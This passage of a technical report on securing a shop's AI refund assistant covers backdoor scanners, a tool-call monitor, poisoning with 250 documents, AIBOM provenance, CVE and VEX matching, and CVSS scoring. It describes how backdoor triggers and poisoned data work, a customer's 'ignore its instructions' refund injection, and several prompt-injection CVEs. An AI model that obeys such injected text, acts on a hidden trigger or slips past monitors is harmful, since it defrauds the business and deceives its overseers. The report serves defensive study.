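| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT's percentages do not match any whole number of models out of six or 12, so the team may have calculated them on a different set. ICLScan detected no backdoors until the team specified exactly what the backdoor did.

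Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have a 25 per cent chance of clearing all 13. The researchers planted the backdoors themselves, with fixed triggers, in all but two of the backdoored models. They acknowledge that an attacker could use a trigger that depends on context, or train the model to ignore inputs that only nearly match the trigger.

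The scanner would need an added measure for improper refunds to suit the shop, because its fourth step measures only how uniform the outputs have become or how much insecure code they contain. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence. It cannot be used on a hosted model, because it needs the weights.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tests this more broadly, on about 800 backdoored models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The inspector has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison. Three methods that use optimisation to search for a trigger never found the planted one. They found other strings that made the models misbehave, much as they would in a model without a backdoor.

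A simpler method did better, though no method reliably found every backdoor. The team put each of about 24,000 random tokens into test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The team had added the planted trigger to the list of candidates, and it stood out wherever the backdoor worked well. So an inspector who tries the right trigger will probably recognise it, but this helps only if the inspector has a way to get it onto the list.

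Some methods give only a clue to a backdoor's trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model with a backdoor triggered by the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The method ranked phrases about deployment first. None of them set off the backdoor, but a person could try variations on them.

The shop could also monitor its assistant's tool calls. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) showed in *SilentCall* that a fine-tuned open-weight agent can pass standard benchmarks while hiding a harmful tool call from its user. They then built a monitor that checks every tool call before it runs. A small model screens the calls, and a larger one processes the conversation behind the most suspicious ones and assesses whether the user's request justified them. The monitor stopped every harmful call in a test of about 10,000 and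 wrongly flagged 1.73 per cent of the legitimate ones. However, all the harmful calls contained the same command, so the test does not show how the monitor would handle varied attacks.

Refunds would be harder to monitor than that command, because a fraudulent refund looks just like a proper one. The shop's monitor would have to check each refund against the order and the returns policy.

### How little poisoned data is enough

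*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker needs to control a certain percentage of a model's training data, which would make large models hard to poison. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other bodies, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They gave the larger models proportionally more data and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set.

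Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then gibberish. The team wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. This behaviour is harmless, and the team could measure it without further training by using perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. An increase of 50 in perplexity meant the text was noticeably damaged.

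The attack failed with 100 planted documents, but 250 were enough at every model size and raised perplexity by more than 200. They were enough even for the 13-billion-parameter model, which had trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of that model's training data. If the attacker had needed 0.1 per cent, as one earlier study assumed, that would have meant planting about 155,000 documents of the same length.

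Fine-tuning gave a similar result, which matters more to the shop. The team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless they included a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The shop therefore can't assume that a large archive of genuine tickets will cancel the effect of the fraudster's.

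The figure of 250 applies to one simple behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. More complicated behaviour, such as misusing a tool in certain situations, might need more examples. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted this early would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

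### Why the dataset's entry would look normal

An AIBOM entry for the 13-billion-parameter model's training data would give the dataset's name, version and hash. All three could be correct even though the dataset was poisoned, because the hash would be computed with the poisoned documents included. Reading a sample would probably not reveal the poisoning either. If all the documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, the dataset would hold roughly 155 million, and an inspector who read 10,000 at random would have less than a 2 per cent chance of seeing a poisoned one.

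Datasets made of web links have another weakness. The publisher distributes a list of addresses, perhaps with captions, and each developer downloads the pages or images separately. A website's owner can change an image after the list is published, or let the domain name expire, and somebody else can then buy it. The list and its hash stay the same, but two developers who download the contents a year apart may train on different data. Publishers can add a hash for each linked file so that developers can detect changes. But this check would also reject files that a website had merely resized or compressed, so developers might skip it.

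The same problem affects text that anyone can edit. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text. That text would make up about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, a common training dataset, which is a far larger share than 250 documents took up. For web data, an AIBOM should therefore give the download date and a hash of the downloaded copy, and the developer needs to keep that copy.

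### Using provenance to narrow the search

Provenance doesn't expose a backdoor, but it greatly narrows an investigation. Suppose the shop notices in November that a few related accounts, whose first ticket dates from June, have received an unusual number of refunds. The archive's records show which monthly batches contain those accounts' tickets, and the AIBOMs show which adapters the shop trained on each batch. Adapters from before June can't have learned from those tickets, so the shop can test the later ones first. The earlier adapters could still have a backdoor, because the fraudster may have had other accounts.

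The shop can also use the tickets to find candidate triggers, by looking for phrases that are common in the suspicious tickets and rare in the others. It can then add each phrase to 200 old tickets for which staff refused a refund. If the assistant grants six refunds without a certain phrase and 150 with it, the shop has probably found the trigger. It can then try variations, since similar phrases may work too.

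The shop has much less information if the problem is in the base model, because it doesn't know what data the developer used. It would have to wait for the developer or an outside researcher to identify a bad source. Anyone with a collection of AIBOMs could then search for models trained on that source and for models derived from those. The search would probably miss many of them, because the records that Erfan and colleagues generated often lacked model-card details, which include the datasets. The models it found would still need testing, because later training may have weakened or removed the backdoor in some of them.

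## Matching the inventory to published vulnerabilities

Inspecting weights is slow and uncertain, but comparing an inventory with published vulnerabilities can take seconds. A vulnerability scanner, which is a different tool from the scanners that read pickle files, looks up each component's name and version in one or more databases. This works well for PyTorch, but it returns nothing for the shop's base model, adapter and tickets, and a hurried reader could take the empty result to mean they are safe.

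### Looking up PyTorch

The search has five steps:

1. The scanner reads the package URL in the shop's record, `pkg:pypi/torch@2.5.1`.
2. It asks a database for every record about the PyPI package `torch`.
3. It compares 2.5.1 with the affected versions in each record and drops the records that do not apply.
4. It lists the rest as candidates. One is CVE-2025-32434, a flaw in PyTorch's restricted loader that affects versions up to 2.5.1 and that version 2.6.0 fixes.
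5. Somebody works out whether the flaw matters in this product, or finds a VEX statement in which the supplier has already done so.

Even the third step can go wrong. PyTorch's developers publish builds for different graphics hardware, with version names such as `2.5.1+cu124`. Python's ordering rules place that build after plain 2.5.1, so a scanner that applies an affected range of "up to 2.5.1" literally could report the build as safe. A vulnerability record that gives the range as "before 2.6.0" avoids the problem.

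The same search gives very different results for the other components:

| Component | What the shop can search with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch 2.5.1 | purl | CVE-2025-32434, among others |
| Base model | Hugging Face purl with a commit, hash of the weight file | Nothing |
| Adapter | Internal name, hash | Nothing |
| Tickets | Internal name, hash | Nothing |

### Names that do not match

A purl records where to download a package, so anyone who has the package can work out its purl. A CPE name consists mainly of a vendor, a product and a version, and NIST keeps the dictionary of accepted names. A scanner that has only a purl must therefore guess or look up the vendor name the dictionary uses. PyTorch began at Meta and now belongs to a foundation under the Linux Foundation, so there are at least three plausible vendors. A wrong guess returns no matches, which is also the result for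 a package with no published vulnerabilities.

Recent records differ in what they give a scanner to work with. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page from a vulnerability-numbering initiative based in Luxembourg, includes these four from August to October 2026:

| Product | CPE | purl | Affected versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | Yes | No | Three ranges, each with a fixed version |
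| Amazon Strands Agents Tools | Yes | No | Before 0.8.5 |
| MoviePilot | No | Yes | Up to 3.1.5 |
| Context7 | No | No | Up to 2.1.2 |

A scanner that searched these records by purl alone could find only MoviePilot. The Context7 record is the hardest to match, because it has neither identifier and spells the vendor's name, Upstash, as "Uptash". The CNA also published it late, on 18 August, although the record gives 5 March as the date the flaw became public.

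Bad names also cause false alarms. At a forum whose notes the CVE Program (2026) published, Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat said that inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers force staff to sort matches by hand and leave customers unsure whether they are affected. Olandt suggested putting the purl of the original source project in the SBOM and querying it directly.

The shop can test its lookup by searching for an old release of the same library with a known vulnerability. If that search also returns nothing, the identifier is probably wrong.

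### Stating whether a flaw matters

A product can contain a flawed library without being vulnerable itself. A VEX statement gives a product one of four statuses for a particular vulnerability: not affected, affected, fixed or under investigation. A supplier who chooses "not affected" should give a reason, for example that the product leaves out the flawed code or never runs it.

Suppose a software company sells the shop's assistant to other retailers. To exploit CVE-2025-32434, an attacker has to get a malicious file into PyTorch's own loading function, `torch.load`. If the assistant opens only safetensors files, it never calls that function, and the company could add this to its CycloneDX record:

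```json
{
  "vulnerabilities": [{
    "id": "CVE-2025-32434",
    "affects": [{ "ref": "pytorch" }],
    "analysis": {
      "state": "not_affected",
      "justification": "code_not_reachable",
      "detail": "Opens only safetensors files; never calls torch.load."
    }
  }]
}
```

The company could also issue the statement as a separate file, which is often more convenient because researchers keep finding flaws after the SBOM is released.

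The company can honestly say the product is not affected only if it knows the format of every model file. The shop's record lists the base model's file as `model.safetensors` but gives only a hash for the adapter. If the adapter is a pickle file, the product might be affected. A later update that let retailers import their own adapters could also make the statement false, even if PyTorch did not change.

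Customers rely on the supplier's word, and a supplier with many flaws to fix has a motive to write "not affected". The stated reason helps because customers can check it. In this case, an engineer could search the product's code and the libraries it uses for calls to `torch.load`.

Each supplier publishes its own statement, so finding the right one can take longer than reading it. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2026), the program launched a pilot on 1 April that lets suppliers that are CNAs add information to other organisations' CVE records as "authorized data publishers". If such a supplier makes a product built on PyTorch, it could describe how a PyTorch flaw affects that product in the flaw's CVE record.

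VEX suits models less well than ordinary software. It needs an agreed identifier for the vulnerability, which a bad model may not have, and the usual reasons for "not affected" concern code. The shop could not claim that its assistant never runs the backdoored part of its base model, because every answer uses the same weights. It would have to show by testing that later training had removed the backdoor or that the refund tool blocked its effects.

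### An empty result for a model

Finding no published vulnerabilities for a widely used library is weak evidence that it has no known flaws. Many people examine PyTorch, and its developers have a procedure for handling vulnerability reports, but developers sometimes fix flaws in public without requesting a CVE number. *VDB Woes* (Jericho, 2026) lists slow additions, conflicting information and missing vulnerabilities as the most common problems with vulnerability databases.

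The empty result is hardly evidence that the shop's base model has no vulnerabilities. Perhaps nobody has tested the model for backdoors, or the tests missed one. A researcher may have reported a backdoor to the developer, who replaced the file without requesting a CVE number. There may also be a record for an earlier model that this one was derived from, which a search for this model's purl would miss.

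The adapter and the tickets could not have produced a match under any circumstances, because nobody outside the shop has seen them.

A scanner report that shows one vulnerability for PyTorch and none for the base model therefore gives the wrong impression of which is safer. Marking the model "not assessed" and linking to any tests the organization has run on it would be more accurate. The CVE format similarly lets a CNA list a product's status as "unknown" when it suspects a problem but has not investigated.

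### The NVD's narrower coverage

Scanners that search by CPE depend heavily on the NVD, because CNAs do not always supply a CPE. Until April 2026, the NVD aimed to analyse every record. NIST (2026) announced that from 15 April its analysts would prioritise flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in "critical software". The last category comes from the 2021 executive order that also promoted SBOMs, and includes software that runs with elevated privileges or has direct access to networks or computing resources.

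Other records still appear in the NVD, but NIST marks them as lowest priority and does not schedule them for analysis. It did the same with almost all its backlog from before 1 March 2026. Users can email NIST to request analysis of a particular record.

NIST blamed the volume of submissions, which it said had risen 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025. It enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45 per cent more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. The 263 per cent figure may be too high. The security company Trend Micro counted a 144 per cent rise in published records over the same period, from 19,776 to 48,164. NIST may be counting something different, or it may have meant that the 2025 total was 263 per cent of the 2020 total.

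The Hacker News (2026) cites an estimate by the security company VulnCheck that NIST had enriched only about 14,000, or 32 per cent, of the vulnerabilities with 2025 numbers. If both counts define enrichment in the same way, at least 28,000 of the 42,000 records that NIST enriched in 2025 had numbers from other years. VulnCheck also found about 10,000 vulnerabilities from 2025 that still had no CVSS score.

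The volume has since grown faster than expected. In April, Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reported that Jerry Gamblin, then at Cisco, had forecast 70,135 new CVEs for all of 2026. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the total had passed 100,000 by 18 November. Analysts working at their 2025 pace would process fewer than half of them.

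NIST will probably give PyTorch vulnerabilities priority under the new rules, because federal agencies almost certainly use PyTorch and it has direct access to computing resources. A small library that connects a language model to a refund tool may meet neither criterion. A scanner can still find a flaw in that library if its CNA supplies a precise version range and an identifier. Otherwise, the record may stay in the NVD indefinitely without a CPE, and a scanner that relies on CPE will not match it to the shop's inventory.

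NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the CNA has given one. This avoids duplicated work, but it removes a second opinion on scores that often come from the company that made the flawed product. NIST's analysts may still add a score if they notice that the existing one does not follow the CVSS guidelines, and users can request one.

### Other databases

The shop has alternatives to the NVD:

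| Database | Run by | How to search it |
|---|---|---|
| OSV | An open-source project started by Google | Package name or purl, with a version or commit |
| GitHub Advisory Database | GitHub | Package name in PyPI and similar collections |
| European Vulnerability Database | ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Vendor, product, CVE number or the database's own number |

OSV is the best starting point for the shop because the shop's inventory already contains purls and most of its software is open source. The European database is more useful for commercial products and gives European organisations a source that does not depend on NIST's priorities.

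These databases copy from one another, so three matches may all come from one researcher's report. Some services merge them; cve.now's *A free CVE feed for agents*, for example, combines OSV, GitHub's advisories, the NVD and the CVE list. Merging saves time but doesn't add version ranges missing from every source. The databases mainly cover packages and products, so they help much less with the base model than with PyTorch.

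NIST is looking for ways to catch up. In August it asked the public how to modernise the NVD for an era of AI-powered vulnerability research (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). CISA followed in September with a framework for improving the quality of CVE data (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*).

### Whether a model can have a CVE number

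Better databases would still not help with models unless CNAs were willing to assign CVE IDs to flaws in them. The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as an exploitable weakness in a product or, more broadly, a set of conditions or "behaviors" that allows someone to violate a security policy, written or unwritten. Neither part of the definition mentions code, and a published model is arguably a product.

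NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes the best-developed case against assigning CVE numbers to flaws in models. It compares a model to a database. In an SQL injection attack, someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. The database is working as designed, so the fault lies with the application that passed the commands on. NVIDIA argues that most attacks on models are similar, because the model turns an input into an output as it always does, and the surrounding application fails to control who can send inputs or what happens to the outputs.

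NVIDIA suggests asking two questions before assigning a number. Has the model failed at its intended job in a way that violates a security property? And is the problem specific to this model, so that a number would help users find and fix it? It goes through the main kinds of attack:

- Attackers can copy a model by sending it many queries. NVIDIA blames the application for allowing unlimited queries or revealing too much detail in the answers.
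- They can extract private training data. NVIDIA regards this as expected model behaviour that the wider system should limit.
- They can write inputs that make the model misclassify an image or ignore its restrictions. NVIDIA again blames the application, for not detecting or containing them.
- They can hide code in a model file. Here the fault is in the framework or file format, and the framework should get the number.
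- They can poison the training data. NVIDIA accepts that a deliberately backdoored model may deserve a number, because the bad weights are a specific file that people can track.

Someone who tries hard enough can get almost any language model to ignore its restrictions, so giving each model a separate CVE for this would add thousands of records without identifying what to install instead.

The argument that a model's behaviour is not a vulnerability if the model works as designed is weaker. The CVE Program's rules recommend treating insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, even though a product with such settings also works as designed. NVIDIA summarises the program's definition of a vulnerability as a breach of a confidentiality, integrity or availability guarantee, but omits the definition's broader second part.

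The CVE Program's advisers have leaned towards NVIDIA's position. The program's AI working group drafted a playbook on when to assign CVE numbers to flaws in AI products, and told the CVE Board (2025) in October that most problems arise in the applications that use models rather than in the models themselves. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* cites an early precedent that fits this view, CVE-2019-20634, which concerns Proofpoint's email filter. The filter put its scores in message headers, and researchers collected enough of them to build a copy of the model. The CVE number belongs to the email product, which revealed the scores.

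### The case for identifiers at the level of the model

Other researchers doubt that a system built around software products can cover models. In a talk at the VulnCon conference, *Identifying and Assigning AI Model Vulnerabilities*, RAND researchers Kian and Ferguson (2025) compared AI flaws with the existing systems for naming, classifying and scoring vulnerabilities, and presented two newer frameworks for disclosing AI flaws. They surveyed the options and offered no new data. One of the frameworks appears to be the one in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), which extends disclosure beyond security vulnerabilities to other flaws.

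The practical argument for assigning CVE numbers to vulnerabilities in AI models is that it helps people coordinate. If a popular base model contained a backdoor, its developer, Hugging Face and thousands of users would need to know that they all meant the same file. With a CVE number, they could use the scanners and alerts they already have. Palo Alto Networks favours this approach in *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* and wants new standards for AI vulnerabilities built into the CVE Program.

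A separate database, the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), could cover a wider range of flaws, but it would need to grow a great deal. It gives each flaw its own number and can attach several reports to it. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counted 40 public vulnerability entries in AVID, 13 from 2022 and 27 from 2023. Hugging Face, by comparison, hosts nearly three million models. The paper also notes that AVID covers flaws from the development phase but not those that arise in use. The shop should not take its base model's absence from AVID as evidence that the model has no flaws.

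The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm, such as a chatbot giving dangerous advice. The reports often do not identify the exact model. They can help the shop decide what to test for, but a scanner cannot match them to a commit or a hash.

### Testing the rules on a poisoned model

Suppose the developer of the shop's base model discovers that someone poisoned its training data, and that a certain phrase makes the published weights produce insecure code. The answer to both of NVIDIA's questions is yes, because the model fails in a way that affects security and the failure is specific to those weights. The CVE Program's rules also favor assigning a CVE number. They advise CNAs to accept a supplier's own view that a vulnerability exists, and to disclose and assign numbers to flaws that require other people to act. If a CNA cannot decide after a reasonable effort, it should assign a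 number.

A model that an attacker made and uploaded purely to do harm would not receive a vulnerability identifier. The rules forbid assigning identifiers to general-purpose malicious code, because malware is not a flaw in a product.

Assigning a CVE ID to the original model is easier than deciding how to number its copies. People may have built a thousand fine-tuned, merged or quantised copies of it. Under the rules, CNAs should assign one ID to products that share the vulnerable code and different IDs to products that do not, but it is unclear what sharing code would mean for these models. A quantised copy may have no weight values in common with the original but still respond to the trigger, while a fine-tuned copy with mostly the same weights may have lost the backdoor. The rules also favour separate IDs for flaws that can be fixed independently, and replacing the original would not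 repair any of the copies. A CNA that is unsure whether products share code should assign different IDs, which could mean a thousand CVE records.

It would be easier to use one record that lists the original by commit and hash and marks known descendants as "affected" or "unknown". Users could then search the `pedigree` fields of their AIBOMs for the original, so the number is worth assigning even if the record can never be complete.

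### Testing the rules on a prompt injection

Suppose a customer tells the shop's assistant to ignore its instructions because a manager has already approved a £500 refund, and the assistant calls the refund tool. The same message might work on many other models. The shop's mistake was to let the model's output trigger a refund without checking the request against the order, and it could fix this in the serving code without changing the weights.

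The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of types of flaw, has had an entry for this, CWE-1427, since 2024. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* credits Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian with submitting it. The entry describes a product that builds prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to tell the user's text from the developer's instructions, so it places the weakness in that product.

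By mid-October 2026, GCVE listed 19 CVE records in this class. The four in the earlier table are all for applications or tools:

- A logged-in GitLab user could insert text into an AI agent's instructions and possibly run commands in other users' names.
- A crafted prompt could get past the point at which Amazon's agent tools ask a person to approve code before running it.
- A web page could contain instructions that made MoviePilot, a media-management program, run an attacker's commands.
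- Poisoned instructions served by Context7, which supplies documentation to coding agents, could make an agent steal passwords and delete files.

Amazon and GitLab both released fixed versions, which a scanner can check for. This supports NVIDIA's view that application-level records lead to repairs, but the repairs block only particular attack routes and leave the underlying model as easy to mislead as before.

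The CVE Program has a rule for products that are vulnerable because they use another product's functions. Each vulnerable product gets its own CVE ID if there is a secure way to use those functions; otherwise, one ID covers them all. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can safely give a language model both untrusted text and powerful tools. Under the rules, a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) that is unsure should assign separate IDs, so each application gets its own record. Someone who thinks there is no safe way could argue for a single ID covering every such system, but that ID would be useless to a scanner.

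Under another rule, getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection method is not normally a vulnerability, unless the method is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. A customer who rewords a message until it gets past the shop's prompt-injection filter has probably not found a new vulnerability in the filter.

The shop would gain little from a CVE number for its own assistant, since nobody else could act on it. The company that sells the assistant to other retailers should request one, because each retailer would have to install the fix. Hosted services can also have CVE numbers, and the CVE format has a tag for products offered only as hosted services.

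### How many CVE records concern AI

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, examined about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. AI agents sorted the records, with one proposing a category and another criticising it. The system then matched the records about attacks on AI to a NIST list of attack types.

| Category | Share of records | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| AI supply chain: ordinary flaws in software used for AI | 1.05% | 1,340 |
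| Adversarial AI: attacks aimed at AI itself | 0.52% | 670 |
| Not related to AI | 98.43% | 126,000 |

Two-thirds of the AI-related records thus describe the kind of flaw that scanners already handle. The adversarial category has grown since 2024, but its 670 records can't all be counted as model flaws, because the category could also include prompt injections in applications.

Maugeri found that some of NIST's attack types hardly appear. Such attacks may be rare, or researchers may not be looking for them or may not think to report them as CVEs. CVE descriptions are also often short, and Maugeri recommends repeating the work with the full advisories and more capable language models.

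A broader definition gives a much larger total. Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues found 6,086 AI-related CVEs from 2018 to 2025 by searching for keywords and then having a language model check the results. Their Trend Micro report, *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, is also the source of the count of published records. By their yearly figures, AI-related CVEs made up 2.8 per cent of all records for 2021 to 2024, nearly twice Maugeri's share, and 4.4 per cent for 2025.

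Much of the difference probably comes from graphics processors. Just over half of Trend Micro's 6,086 records concern hardware and its drivers, and many of those flaws would affect a gaming computer as much as an AI system. Maugeri's 128,000 CVEs may also leave out most of 2025, the year with the most AI-related records. Trend Micro counted about 119,000 CVEs of all kinds for 2021 to 2024, so the other 9,000 or so may cover only the first few months of 2025.

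The shop can't learn much about its base model from either total. Trend Micro's "AI model security" category has 876 records, but it covers the software that serves and validates models. Among the records that listed a type of weakness, the most common was cross-site scripting, a decades-old flaw in which an attacker gets a web page to run malicious code in a visitor's browser. Unsafe loading of files, the problem with pickle, came third.

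### Flaws in AI and flaws found by AI

In 2026 the CVE Program paid more attention to the flaws AI can find in other software than to flaws in AI itself. The August revision of its rules kept the ban on using the type of technology as the only basis for deciding whether to assign a CVE ID, but did not add a rule for model weights or training data. The most relevant change clarified when bypassing an imperfect defence counts as a vulnerability.

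More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for the July forum on AI-assisted vulnerability discovery. Some participants said there were at least ten times as many vulnerability reports as before. They also described duplicates, false alarms and polished reports about nonexistent flaws, which take staff a long time to disprove. Ben Edwards of Empirical Security saw signs of recent growth in published records but warned against relying on anecdotes, since people must still review each finding before it becomes a CVE.

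The CVE Program has also designed a six-month trial, the *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, in which companies that build the most advanced models could assign CVE numbers to flaws their AI finds in other suppliers' products. A person would have to validate each finding, and the company would have to supply reproducible evidence. The company may not assign a number if the supplier is itself a CNA. Otherwise, it may do so after 72 hours unless another CNA has already acted.

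The trial could make matching easier because each record must identify the product by its repository or download and give the most usable version information available, such as a range of releases. A scanner could match these details more easily than a misspelt vendor name. The company should also propose a fix where it can, and must not assign a number if the flaw is reachable only in an unsupported or unrealistic installation.

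Users may also want to know whether AI helped to write a record. GCVE's *AI-Assisted Vulnerability Information Annotation* (June 2026) sets out a way to label records that people created, enriched or analysed with AI. The shop's staff could use the label to see whether AI had helped to produce a version range, but they would still need to check the range against PyTorch's release notes.

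## Calculating a CVSS score for a flaw in AI software

A scanner that matches PyTorch 2.5.1 to CVE-2025-32434 will usually show a severity score for the vulnerability. The published scores are 9.3 under CVSS 4.0 and 9.8 under CVSS 3.1, both critical. An analyst who accepts the same facts about the code could still defend a score of 7.8, because the score depends partly on how the analyst expects people to use PyTorch.

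### The flaw and its published scores

Setting `weights_only=True` makes PyTorch's `torch.load` function use a restricted loader, but in versions with this flaw, a malicious file could still run commands. In a comment on a Red Hat bug report opened by Hanwate (2025), Alexander Lent explains that the restriction did not cover an older tar-based file format.

The official record, the CVE Program's *PyTorch* (2025), dates from 18 April 2025 and lists every version before 2.6.0 as affected. GitHub, the CNA that assigned the CVE number, supplied a CVSS 4.0 vector string that gives a score of 9.3. The string begins `CVSS:4.0/AV:N/AC:L`. After the version label, each pair of abbreviations is a metric and its value, so `AV:N` means the attack vector is the network.

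Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) attributes the CVSS 3.1 vector, which gives a score of 9.8, to the NVD. The vector describes a simple network attack that requires no account and no action by a user. The damage stays within the system that contains the flaw, but the impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability is high.

### The eight metrics of CVSS 3.1

FIRST's specification gives numerical values for seven of the eight base metrics. The eighth, scope, determines which version of the formula applies.

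| Metric | What the analyst decides | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | How close the attacker has to be | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions the attacker does not control | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
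| User interaction (UI) | Whether somebody else has to do something | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Whether the damage crosses into something with its own access controls | Unchanged or changed |
| Confidentiality (C) | How much information the attacker can read | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |
| Integrity (I) | How much the attacker can alter | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |
| Availability (A) | How far the attacker can stop the service | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

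If the scope changes, low privileges count as 0.68 and high privileges as 0.50.

Most of the metrics for the PyTorch flaw are easy to score. Attack Complexity is Low because a malicious file should work every time. Privileges Required is None because the attacker needs no account on the victim's machine. An attacker who can run commands can read data, change it and shut down the service, so the confidentiality, integrity and availability impacts are all High.

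Scope is harder to determine. FIRST (2019) gives the example of a PDF reader that lets a malicious document damage other files on the same computer. The scope is unchanged because the reader has no access controls separate from those of the operating system. PyTorch has none either, so a similar flaw in PyTorch would also leave the scope unchanged.

Analysts also have to assume that the system is configured the way the attack needs, as long as that configuration is reasonable. PyTorch 2.5.1 does not use the restricted loader by default, but analysts score the flaw as if the user had turned the loader on.

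That leaves attack vector and user interaction, and these cause the disagreement.

### The CVSS 3.1 formula

The formula calculates impact and exploitability separately, then adds them:

```
Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

ISS            = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

Impact
  unchanged    = 6.42 × ISS
  changed      = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)^15

Base score
  Impact ≤ 0   = 0
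  unchanged    = Roundup(min(Impact + Exploitability, 10))
  changed      = Roundup(min(1.08 × (Impact + Exploitability), 10))
```

ISS stands for impact sub-score. "Roundup" rounds up to the next tenth, so 4.02 becomes 4.1. The factor of 1.08 applies to the whole sum, not just to the impact.

For the PyTorch flaw, the impact part is the same however the attacker delivers the file:

- ISS = 1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44 = 0.9148
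- Impact = 6.42 × 0.9148 = 5.87

With a network attack and no user interaction, exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. The sum is 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8. The other two plausible readings change only one or two of the numbers:

| Reading | AV | UI | Exploitability | Sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user opens a malicious file on their own machine | Local, 0.55 | Required, 0.62 | 1.83 | 7.71 | 7.8, high |
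| The attack comes over the network, but a user has to act | Network, 0.85 | Required, 0.62 | 2.84 | 8.71 | 8.8, high |
| The attack comes over the network and nobody has to act | Network, 0.85 | None, 0.85 | 3.89 | 9.76 | 9.8, critical |

If the analyst also decided that the scope had changed, the last reading would reach the maximum of 10.0.

### Which reading the guidance supports

The guidance supports a score of 7.8 when a person downloads a model and loads it. FIRST tells analysts to choose "local" when a user has to download or receive malicious content, however it is delivered, so a document from a website gets the same value as the same document on a USB stick. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document* also includes tricking somebody into opening a malicious document in its definition of "local".

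The 8.8 reading has the weakest support because it relies on a user opening the file but still counts the attack as coming over the network. OSV's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) nevertheless uses this combination to score a later flaw in the same restricted loader at 8.8. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856*, the attacker has to convince a user to load a malicious file, so "local" would have been more consistent. PyTorch fixed the later flaw in version 2.10.0, so upgrading to 2.6.0 would protect the shop from the 2025 flaw but not from this one.

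The 9.8 score fits a system that loads strangers' files automatically. For example, a website might accept models from anyone and open each one to measure its accuracy. An attacker could send the file over the internet, and nobody at the website would have to do anything for the attack to work.

### Scoring a library without knowing the application

PyTorch is a library, so an analyst scoring a flaw in it does not know whether it will run on a researcher's laptop or on a web server that accepts uploads. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023), like the guide for version 3.1, recommends that the analyst assume the reasonable worst case for how programs use the library and state the assumptions where possible. For example, a program that accepts images from strangers over a network could reasonably use a library that converts image files, so the attack vector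 for a flaw in that library is "network".

This supports the published 9.8 for PyTorch itself. The restricted loader is meant for opening files that people do not fully trust, so an upload service that relied on it would be using it as intended. Under the rule, analysts score the reasonable worst case, even if most people load models by hand. By the same argument, the 2026 flaw would also be scored as a "network" attack with no user interaction, unless an upload service could not trigger it. Its 8.8 is therefore hard to reconcile with the 9.8 for the earlier flaw.

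The CVE record for the 2025 flaw includes GitHub's vector but not the use of PyTorch that GitHub assumed when scoring it. If the record had included one sentence about upload services, users would have known when the high score applied to them.

Anyone who builds a product on the library should recalculate the score for that product. The flaw would score 7.8 at the shop if staff loaded pickle adapters by hand, and 0 if the assistant never called `torch.load`.

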